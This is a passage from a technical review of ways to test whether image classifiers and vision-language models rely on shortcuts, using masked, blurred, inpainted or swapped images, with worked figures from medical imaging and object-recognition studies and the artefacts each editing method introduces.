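Every network did well on the kind of image it had trained on. For effusion, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole bounding box hidden, which removes much of the picture, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. As a baseline, the researchers predicted each condition from the patient's recorded birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. This gave AUCs of 0.72 for effusion, 0.60 for pneumonia and between 0.70 and 0.77 for the other conditions. The networks beat the baseline throughout, so the area outside the lungs must give them more information than those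 three facts do.

Some of this may not be a shortcut. The heart lies outside the lung outline, and fluid around the lungs can too, so masking only the lungs leaves some core content visible. Masking the whole bounding box is a stricter test because the box also covers the heart. The outline of a mask can also reveal information, which the next section discusses.

The network trained on full images, as an ordinary classifier would be, did better on X-rays with the lungs masked than on X-rays showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. When only the area inside the lungs' outline was visible, its AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was near or below chance. It did much better when the whole bounding box around the lungs was visible.

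The unfamiliarity of the masked images probably explains part of the result, so it does not establish that the network ignores the lungs. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for each full image and its masked copies, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 for images without lungs and only 0.76 for images with nothing but lungs, so the lungs-only images were less familiar to the network. Unfamiliarity does not easily explain the good score without lungs, because it should lower a score.

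The researchers then enlarged the masks step by step. With the lungs hidden, the AUC for most conditions fell most sharply only at a dilation factor of 100 or more, when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image. With only the lungs visible, the visible area had to be dilated by a factor of 50 before the results came close to those on full images. Testing a range of mask sizes is more informative than testing one, because if the network had needed only a thin strip of lung that the original mask missed, a small enlargement would have ruined its score.

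To test whether a doctor could do the same, the team showed a radiology resident with five years of experience 75 images, three for each combination of condition and masking. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs. The result suggests that the network uses something other than the signs doctors look for, but it comes from one reader, who also found the full images difficult without knowing the direction of the beam.

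Masking a whole region doesn't show which cue the model uses, so Sourget and colleagues also used SHAP, which hides small parts of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. In one X-ray, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. The two often occur together, but neither has to cause the other. In images with the lungs masked, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge for no apparent reason.

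They also expected the networks trained without lungs to do badly on X-rays from another source, since shortcuts often don't carry over. These networks did score only between 0.51 and 0.63 on the NIH images. But they were tested on full images, which they had never seen, and that could also explain the low scores, apart from the change of hospital. The networks trained on lungs alone were also new to full images, and they were often close to chance too.

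### When the shortcut lies inside the region

The same study includes 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from a collection called Chákṣu. The task is to detect glaucoma, which doctors judge largely from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow inside it. Here the masks gave a reassuring result:

| Part of the eye visible in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
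| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only the bounding box of the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the bounding box | 0.44 |

The networks did worst without the disc, as they should, but a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong feature. A wide cup relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, while the size of the disc alone is not. To test whether the networks used size, the researchers enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there, so the network was using a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma.

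This finding applies to a network trained on cut-out discs, where the mask makes disc size very obvious. A network trained on full photographs may not rely on disc size as heavily. If it does rely on size that much, the results could be unfair, because disc size varies between populations.

The invented hospital has the same problem. Its calipers lie on the structure that the operator measured, so a rectangle that covers the structure also hides the calipers. A classifier that uses only the calipers is right on 80% of the full images. When the rectangle is masked, it labels every image healthy and its accuracy falls to 50%. When only the rectangle's contents are visible, its accuracy returns to 80%. A classifier that uses the tissue could give the same results, so region masking can't reveal that this one ignores it. To detect the shortcut, the tester has to erase only the calipers.

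### Hiding the object in the question

Companies rarely let outsiders retrain their vision-language models, so tests of these models usually mask only the test images. The region of interest also changes with the question. For example, if the question is about a kettle, the kettle is the core cue.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks. In one benchmark, POPE, models answer whether a given object is in a photograph. When the correct answer was yes, the researchers located the object automatically, then blacked out its exact shape, blacked out its bounding box, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered yes.

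| | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

The second column is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a black patch in the shape of a kettle still shows the kettle's outline. A box removes the outline, and the rate fell further for every model. But the box only hides the object, and someone who sees a stove with a black rectangle on it might reasonably guess that a kettle is behind it. Replacing the object removes this ambiguity because the correct answer is then "no", and the models were still wrong 27% to 63% of the time.

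Most of these wrong answers seem to come from the rest of the scene rather than from the question. With no image, the models' accuracy on POPE was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is chance. Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), which is zero when a model assigns both answers equal probability. The margin was near zero with no image. It fell after every edit to the object, but it was still clearly higher after the object was replaced than with no image.

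Most models hardly ever chose "unknown" when it was offered as a third answer, which limits the option's use for exposing guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of heavily noisy images but for none of the questions without an image.

### Blurring instead of covering

A blur removes detail without adding a black patch. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region that each question was about and measured how far the output moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

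$$\text{VSI} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

Here p(a) is the model's probability for answer a on the original image, and p′(a) is its probability after blurring. Zhang counts a question as insensitive if this index is below 0.05. Across six open models and three visual perception benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive.

The threshold allows larger changes than it may appear to. If a model's probability of yes falls from 90% to 80%, the index is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037, which counts as insensitive. If the probability falls from 55% to 45%, the index is only 0.020, even though the model's answer changes from yes to no.

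The models did use the images to some extent. For Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left the output nearly unchanged on 41.5% of 200 questions, but blurring the whole image did so on only 6%. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This suggests that the insensitivity comes at least as much from the pictures and questions, for example when the scene makes the answer obvious, as from a fault in any one model.

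Zhang argues that the models detect the change but fail to use it. On 83 insensitive questions, a probe of each model's vision encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a detectable blur may not hide the answer. A blurred spoon, for example, is usually still recognizable. Zhang also chose the 83 questions because one model's output had barely changed on them, so few changes were to be expected.

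Insensitive answers, like sensitive ones, are usually correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of the questions and on none of the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that models often miss, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive fifth.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole images in seven steps, until no outlines were recognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. A model that guessed yes or no at random would match its original answer on one blurred image half the time, but would match it on all seven only once in 128 times. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct.

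This rules out random guessing but not a consistent default answer. A model might use the image properly but answer no whenever it can't make out the object. After blurring, all its original no answers would stay the same, and nearly all its yes answers would change to no. On a benchmark where about half the correct answers are no, this model would also leave about half its answers unchanged, and most of those would be right. Reporting the unchanged answers separately for yes and no would show whether this is happening. Zhou and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains visible after blurring.

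### Blank, swapped and edited medical images

The crudest form of the test removes the whole image. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) picked 60 questions from an Italian medical exam that they judged impossible to answer properly without the image. They replaced each image with the same blank placeholder and asked every question ten times.

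| | Real image | Blank image | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Guessing among five options would give 20%. The models must have got most of their answers from the text, or from memory if the exam was in their training data. One question describes a growing brown patch with a rough surface and clear margins on a 73-year-old man, and GPT-4o diagnosed it correctly without the photograph. The models also described findings in the blank images, such as abnormal heart traces.

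Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop in score as the best evidence that a model uses the images. But they report that the score fell largely because GPT-4o refused to answer, sometimes on the grounds that it could get no information from the picture. The drop therefore mostly measures how often the model refuses instead of guessing. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

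Giving the model a different picture avoids most refusals. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* (2026) reports such a test before and after a medical model was trained with rewards for correct answers. Training on images and text gave the highest accuracy of the three versions compared, 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with the picture fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Some answers should stay the same, since two different scans can both show a healthy lung. Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced chest X-rays with ones showing the opposite diagnosis. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: several systems kept many of their original answers, and a language model that saw only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that saw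 the images.

Swapping the whole picture changes everything in it at once, so it can't show whether the model used the lesion. Gurram and colleagues used inpainting to erase only the lesion from 219 scans and photographs, then asked nine current commercial models whether it was there. The models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the intact images. Once the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images. Models with nearly the same accuracy on intact images differed by up to 20 points on the edited ones.

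Radiology reports need a different test design, because the model writes several statements about one image. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (*SHOVIR*, 2026) used two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the location of each finding. They covered the boxes and compared the reports that eight models wrote before and after. They call it a direct shortcut if a finding stays in the report after its own box is covered. They call it a contextual shortcut if a finding disappears from the report when the boxes of other diseases are covered, although its own is still visible.

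Both kinds varied widely between models and between the two collections, and the models that wrote the best reports did not always depend most on the right regions. The contextual kind is open to dispute because some loss of detection may reflect sound reasoning. Doctors also treat one finding as a reason to suspect another, such as fluid around the lungs in a patient with an enlarged heart.

### Locating suspect regions automatically

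Dividing an image into a lesion and everything else leaves a lot of "everything else". Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August 2026, use a method that narrows it down. It requires three networks:

1. the network under test
2. a reference network that learned the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, no longer predicts the label
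3. a network trained to recognise the attribute itself

For each image, they make a map of how much each part contributed to each network's output, divide the maps into a grid and rank the squares. They call the ranks u for the tested network, w for the reference network and v for the attribute network. A linear regression then removes from u and v whatever w can predict, and the shortcut score is the correlation between the remainders:

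$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w})$$

A high score means the tested network and the attribute network emphasise the same places more than the task explains. Mapping each square's contribution to the correlation shows which regions are suspect. Swapping v and w gives a map of the regions that matter for the task. A shortcut may lie in different places in different images, so the researchers also group images with similar maps.

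To check the maps, they trained networks on deliberately skewed data and then masked 32 of the 256 squares in each test image, choosing those with the highest shortcut scores, those with the highest task scores, or random ones. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the networks when the squares were chosen using the group maps. ResNet is a convolutional network and ViT is a transformer.

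| Images and attribute | Accuracy without masks | Shortcut squares masked | Task squares masked | Random squares masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex (ResNet) | 76.5% | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Chest X-rays, sex (ViT) | 79.8% | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 |
| Birds, background (ResNet) | 89.1% | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Birds, background (ViT) | 81.4% | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 |
| Lymph node tissue, hospital (ResNet) | 84.7% | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |

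In the first four rows, masking the suspect squares did not hurt performance, but masking the same number of random squares did. In the tissue images, the maps were little better than chance at finding squares the network didn't need. The staining and scanner probably reveal the hospital, and they affect the whole image, so masking one region can't hide it.

Masking a region can do no harm simply because the network never used it, as with an empty corner. A better sign of a shortcut is that masking the region makes the network treat the subgroups more equally. With the suspect squares masked in chest X-rays, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank by 5.9 points for the ResNet, but random masks shrank it by 5.7 on average. The ViT result is much more convincing, because the gap shrank by 7.3 points with the suspect squares masked and grew by 23.2 with random masks. Achara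 and colleagues call these masking tests inconclusive, partly because masked images differ from the ones the networks trained on.

The method also requires the user to specify which attribute to look for, because it can't identify which attribute is the problem. When the attribute was the patient's sex, for example, the method indicated that the network detected it from the area around the breasts and below the lungs in chest X-rays.

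### Why an answer can stay the same

A model that gives the same answer after the region of interest is masked may be using a shortcut. It may also be guessing from the question, using legitimate evidence elsewhere in the image, or using part of the core cue that the mask missed. Gurram and colleagues collected enough additional data to distinguish some of these causes.

The wording of the question is the easiest possible cause to check, by asking the question without an image. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the lesion images with plain grey, none of the nine models reported the finding, and all asked for a better picture. The question alone therefore didn't produce the false reports. But a model might not report a finding in a grey rectangle and still tend to report one in any image of a bowel, so unedited lesion-free images of the same type are a better comparison. The models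 reported findings in 9.0% to 30.9% of those, though Gurram and colleagues note that some of these reports may be correct. These rates are still lower than the rates for images with erased lesions, so a general tendency to say yes seems to explain only part of the result.

If the question is vague, a model can be right to give the same answer after a region is masked. For example, the correct answer to "Is there an abnormality?" is still yes if the patient has a second abnormality that the mask doesn't cover. In images of the bowel, the models reported a problem in 52.4% of cases when asked general questions like this, but in 26.9% when the question named a polyp. Only 24 of the images had the specific question, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. Testers should still name the finding whenever possible.

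To check whether the mask missed something, experts can examine the edited images without knowing which ones were edited. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist did this for 36 of the erased lesions and still saw the finding in 16. The models reported it in 64.6% of those 16 images and in 43.3% of the 20 that the specialists accepted as clear. Leftover traces of the lesion evidently explain some of the unchanged answers, but far from all. If no expert is available, the tester can enlarge the mask in small steps, as Sourget and colleagues did. A sharp fall in the model's performance after the first few steps suggests that the original mask was too tight.

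Legitimate evidence outside the masked region is harder to rule out. A tumour can push neighbouring tissue aside, and pneumonia can affect areas beyond the outlined region. If experts can still make the diagnosis from the masked image and point to what they used, the model may be using the same evidence. If they can't, as with the resident and the X-rays without lungs, a shortcut is more likely. But the model might also detect real signs of disease that people miss.

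The tester has to find the cue and edit it to settle the question. Hiding the remaining parts of the image one at a time shows which ones the answer depends on, unless two parts carry the same information. If either of two hospital marks is enough to identify the hospital, hiding only one doesn't change the answer, so the tester has to hide both. Once the answer seems to depend on a particular part, as it did with the pacemaker, the tester can erase that part from X-rays of enlarged hearts and paste it into X-rays of normal ones.

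## Errors introduced by the mask, the fill and the image editor

The main objection to pixel edits is that an edited image may look unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to the edit rather than to the loss of the cue.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much a fill can lower accuracy by making images look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50 networks trained on intact photographs correctly classified 76.68% of intact test images but only 0.5% of damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53% on the damaged test images. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to recognise most of the photographs, and the drop to 0.5% came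 mainly from the damaged images' unfamiliar look.

Erasing a set of calipers changes far fewer pixels than that, but even a small edit can mislead the tester if its side effect looks like the effect of a shortcut.

### Fills that favour particular classes

A convolutional network can't skip part of an image, so if the tester paints a region black, the network processes the black pixels as part of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting errors missingness bias.

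Researchers divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out the squares in random order. With half the squares black, a ResNet-50 far too often gave one of a few answers unrelated to the photograph, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares somewhat resemble. The network's answers also changed rapidly when they hid the least important squares first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause.

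Because "carton" is on that list, covering the watermark with black squares to test the watermark shortcut in ImageNet may itself push the network towards "carton". The tester may then wrongly conclude that the watermark made no difference.

Masking can also bias medical classifiers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and gave the scans to a vision transformer trained to detect tumours. Its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, and even when the researchers did not mask the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

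The invented hospital's tester would expect a classifier that relies on calipers to shift towards "healthy" once the calipers are hidden. But if the tester covers them with black boxes, a classifier that ignores calipers might make the same shift in response to the boxes.

To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking:

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

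Here p(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after masking. Suppose a classifier labels 50% of intact scans as diseased, but only 20% after random patches are blacked out. The bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19, where 0 means that masking did not change these shares.

The masks have to be placed at random to measure the bias that masking itself introduces. If they always cover the calipers, the predictions may shift because the shortcut is hidden. The measure also misses errors that cancel out. If 100 predictions change from healthy to diseased and another 100 change the other way, the measured bias is zero, so it makes sense to also report the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change.

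### Masks that reveal what they hide

A mask cut along an object's outline leaves its silhouette, as with the blacked-out kettle. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much the silhouette helps a ResNet-50 classify the image. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and covered the object along its outline. For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the image. The rearranged mask covers just as much of the image, but its shape no longer resembles the object.

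Accuracy should be much higher with the rearranged mask than with the object completely covered, because parts of the object are visible again. For sunglasses and obelisks, this difference was much smaller with black and grey masks than with a masking method that hides the silhouette from the network. In some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the object completely covered. A tester might conclude from these results that the network recognised sunglasses from the face around them, when it was using the shape of the mask. The fill colour may have helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

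The colour can also cause the opposite error, making the test understate how much the network can get from the surroundings. With a black mask over a prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse", a different bird. The surroundings might have been enough to suggest a prairie grouse, but the mask matched another class better.

Mask shapes are a bigger problem when the tester trains a new model on masked images, because the model can learn to associate each shape with a class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on masks alone, with no pixels from the photographs. The masks marked the pixels that mattered most to an earlier classifier, so they tended to follow the object. The network recognised the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with almost 80% accuracy, compared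 with 85% for the full photographs.

The mask's shape could affect tests on chest X-rays with the lungs masked out. The inner edge of each lung runs along the heart, so a mask that follows the lungs also shows roughly how wide the heart is. A network trained on such images could detect an enlarged heart from the mask. Using a bounding box instead removes most of this information, though the box's size and proportions still vary with the patient's anatomy.

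### Fills that leave traces

Even if the outline reveals nothing, the fill may show where the edit was. Rong and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers to mark which pixels of an image were filled in. When the fill was a single colour, the network was almost never wrong.

The border of the filled area can also affect a model. Many filters in a convolutional network respond to edges, and a flat patch creates edges that weren't in the scene. Balasubramanian and Feizi found unusually strong activations along the border of a masked square when they set the values inside it to zero.

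If the tester edits only the diseased images, any trace of the edit becomes a new cue for disease. A model trained before the edits can't have learned this cue, but a model trained on the edited collection can. It is safer to apply the same kind of edit to both diseased and healthy images.

### Bounding boxes, other fills and inpainting

The simplest way to avoid revealing an object's outline is to mask its whole bounding box, as the tests on everyday objects did. But the box also hides whatever lies beside the object. In a test of whether a model recognises sunglasses from the nose and ears, a rectangle over the sunglasses may cover part of both. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle could itself suggest a class such as "box" or "crate".

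Comparing several fills shows whether a result depends on the choice of fill. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method similar to SHAP, with eight fill colours. For a ResNet-50, the parts of the image that seemed most important with one colour matched those for another colour hardly better than random choices would. A tester who used only one colour could have blamed the wrong part of the image.

Agreement between fills is weaker evidence if the fills are alike. Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the data, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and all gave results close to those for black. If black, grey and green patches all change the answer, the tester learns little more than from the black patch alone. Adding a fill that works differently, such as inpainting, is a better check.

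Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Like the blurred spoon, the photographs stayed roughly recognisable even when Jain and colleagues blurred the whole image.

Inpainting makes the edited image look more natural, which should reduce both the bias and the traces. But a generative model may fill the gap with whatever usually belongs there. If the tester hides a dog's snout, the model will most likely paint another snout. It could also replace a ruler with another ruler if it has learned that skin photographs usually contain one.

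The most general remedy is a placebo edit, which has the same kind of side effects as the real edit but leaves the suspected cue unchanged. It has to match the real edit in shape as well as size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained networks to recognise bird species after hiding half of each image. Accuracy was 71.0% when the hidden pixels were scattered but 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle, so scattered pixels would be a poor placebo for a solid mask.

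### Hiding the region inside the network

With access to a model's code, the tester can make the network ignore the hidden region and so avoid the need for a fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which does this for convolutional networks. At each layer that slides a filter over the image, the method works as follows:

1. It deletes all values inside the hidden region.
2. It fills a narrow strip just inside the region's border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that there is no sharp edge.
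3. It applies the filter as usual.
4. It keeps only the outputs that depend on at least one visible value, and passes the updated mask to the next layer.

Near the end, the network averages its features over the whole image. Layer masking rescales this average so that the hidden area doesn't dilute it.

With this method, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the 16-by-16 squares hidden. Each figure in the table is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image hidden, so a higher figure means the network stayed more accurate.

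| | Random squares first | Most important squares first | Least important squares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey fills, hiding random squares did more damage than hiding the most important ones first, the reverse of what a test of importance should show. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most important squares tend to lie together, while random ones form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, hiding the most important squares did the most damage.

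The strip of averaged values is essential. Replacing those values with zeros lowered the average result across all the tests from 0.560 to 0.450, barely above the 0.440 for a plain grey fill.

Vision transformers allow a simpler method. A transformer divides the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The tester can drop the tokens for the hidden patches and run the rest of the network on the others. Jain and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the skew towards particular classes. Blacking out the patches biased their transformer much less than the ResNet-50, but more than dropping the tokens did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the method to look for shortcuts, and gives examples of masked photographs that transformers classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not.

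Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a shortcut test. They removed people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the models still reported the same other objects. The transformer, with the tokens covering the people dropped, was more consistent than the ResNet-50, with the people filled in black. Some of the changes in the ResNet's predictions could easily have been mistaken for evidence that it used people as a cue for other objects.

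Dropping tokens is too coarse for small cues, because the whole patch has to be dropped if any pixel in it should disappear. Suppose a horizontal caliper line is 40 pixels long and 5 pixels wide in the model's input, covering 200 pixels. Depending on its position, it touches three to eight patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so dropping them removes 768 to 2,048 pixels. A round lesion 40 pixels across covers only about 1,260 pixels, so the edit could delete most of it. Layer masking follows the mask pixel by pixel, which makes it more suitable for calipers, although the tester has to adapt it to each network's design.

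### Retraining on edited images

Another way to make edited images familiar is to train on them. Hooker and colleagues use this approach in ROAR (remove and retrain), a method for evaluating tools that rank pixels by importance. They replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels probably mattered. They repeat the training five times for each setting because results vary between runs.

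Retraining removes much of the bias, but the new model may learn cues that the original never used, as in the tests on X-rays without lungs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the original. Retraining also takes a lot of computation.

Training a network on images with grey patches doesn't solve the problem of masks whose shape reveals the object they cover. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained this way. It coped well with grey fills, but for some classes, including sunglasses, it still appeared to use the shape of the mask.

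Rong and colleagues developed ROAD (remove and debias) to avoid both the leak and the retraining. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the method solves a system of equations to fill them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

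ROAD fills removed pixels less conspicuously than a single colour does, and retraining made little difference to its ranking of eight importance methods on CIFAR-10. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the pixels were filled with a single colour. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

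These results may not carry over to large masks. When missing pixels are scattered, their visible neighbours are a good guide to their values. In the middle of a masked lung, the nearest visible pixels are far away, so the fill becomes a smooth patch that doesn't look like a lung.

Both methods also favour rankings that produce solid masks. Song and colleagues smoothed the importance maps, which can't add information about the model, yet scores improved in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the method and the type of smoothing. A larger fall in accuracy may therefore reflect a more compact mask rather than a more important cue.

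Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its output instead. If z is the list of scores that the model gives the classes, their method, MCal, replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction sets W and b so that the corrected outputs on masked images match the model's original outputs on the intact ones. For two classes, W and b together contain only six numbers. The correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans.

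For a shortcut test, the masks used to fit MCal's correction must be random. If they covered the calipers, the correction would learn to restore the original answers and could hide the effect the tester is looking for. MCal also requires the model's scores for each class, which some companies don't provide.

### Checking the work of a generative editor

Generative editors can make changes that a simple fill can't, such as turning a red traffic light green, but they may also make unrequested changes. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) used such an editor to test whether models rely on the features named in their explanations. The test had no automatic check on the edits, and the paper lists unintended changes as a problem to solve.

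The 2026 version of the method adds a check. In one example from Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, a model identifies a racket by its strings, and the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. Before the researchers question the model again, software checks the edited image:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and works out which object should change, and whether the edit adds, alters or removes something.
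2. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object. They use the edited image if the object is new and the original image otherwise. The software then widens the outline slightly.
3. The software aligns the two images to correct small shifts and distortions.
4. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour and edges differ enough from the original, or if the structure around it does.
5. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it.

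If an edit fails the check, the researchers run the editor once more. This fixes about 20% of the failures, and they exclude the rest. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one human judge 115 times and with another 122 times. The two judges agreed with each other 111 times.

The choice of editor had little effect on the final scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of consistent responses was 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with another. Changing the language model that planned the edits and judged the answers had a larger effect, lowering these figures to 0.53 and 0.54.

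The 30% limit is too generous for most shortcut tests. If the calipers occupy 1% of a scan, an editor could remove them, redraw the whole lesion and still pass the check. A tester should set a much stricter limit for the region of interest. An even better option is to paste only the masked part of the editor's output into the original image. This keeps everything outside the mask unchanged, though it may leave a visible seam. The check also measures only where the image changed, so a person still has to confirm that the traffic light is green.

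*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often edits fail such an inspection. The researchers used Gemini to make images that contradict what models expect, such as a peacock with three legs. Two people who didn't know the intended answer then answered the question about each image. The researchers kept an image only if both people gave the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

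| What the edit changed | Candidates | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 192 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 128 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 78 | 50.6% |
| Colour | 135 | 120 | 15 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 13 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 426 | 54.5% |

At these rates, a tester would need about 560 candidates for colour and 1,370 for the number of legs to get 500 usable images of each. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators may tend to produce familiar arrangements, though some images were rejected only because they were unclear. If they are right, the editor tends to fail on the unusual images that are most useful for the test.

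Discarding failed edits also limits the results to images where the change was easy to make and easy to see, and a model may do worse on subtler changes. The tester should therefore report the rejection rate for each type of edit, and reject images before looking at the tested model's answers.

To deal with the editor's traces, Wang and colleagues also had Gemini generate or regenerate the images that didn't contradict expectations. Both groups of images then came from the same generator, so its general style couldn't distinguish them. This is worth doing whenever the editor redraws the whole image, because models can detect processing differences that people can't see.

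| Edit | Likely side effect | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey patches | Predictions shift towards particular classes | Random patches cause the same shift | Compare with a placebo edit, or hide the region inside the network |
| Mask along the object's outline | The silhouette reveals the object | A person can name the object from the mask | Use a bounding box or layer masking |
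| Bounding box | Neighbouring evidence disappears too | The box overlaps other relevant content | Report the overlap, or use layer masking |
| Blur | The cue survives | A person can still recognise it | Blur more strongly, or replace the content |
| Inpainting | The hidden content returns, or the texture looks wrong | The object reappears, or there is a smooth patch | Have someone inspect the images, and try a second fill |
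| Dropping tokens | Nearby content disappears with the cue | The dropped patches are much larger than the cue | Report the area removed, or use layer masking |
| Retraining on masked images | The new model learns from the masks or from cues that the original ignored | A network given only the masks beats chance | Use a less conspicuous fill, and test the original model as well |
| Generative editing | Other parts of the image change | Subtracting the original from the edited copy shows differences outside the mask | Paste only the masked part into the original, and check the result by eye |

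## Control edits and the measurement of reliance

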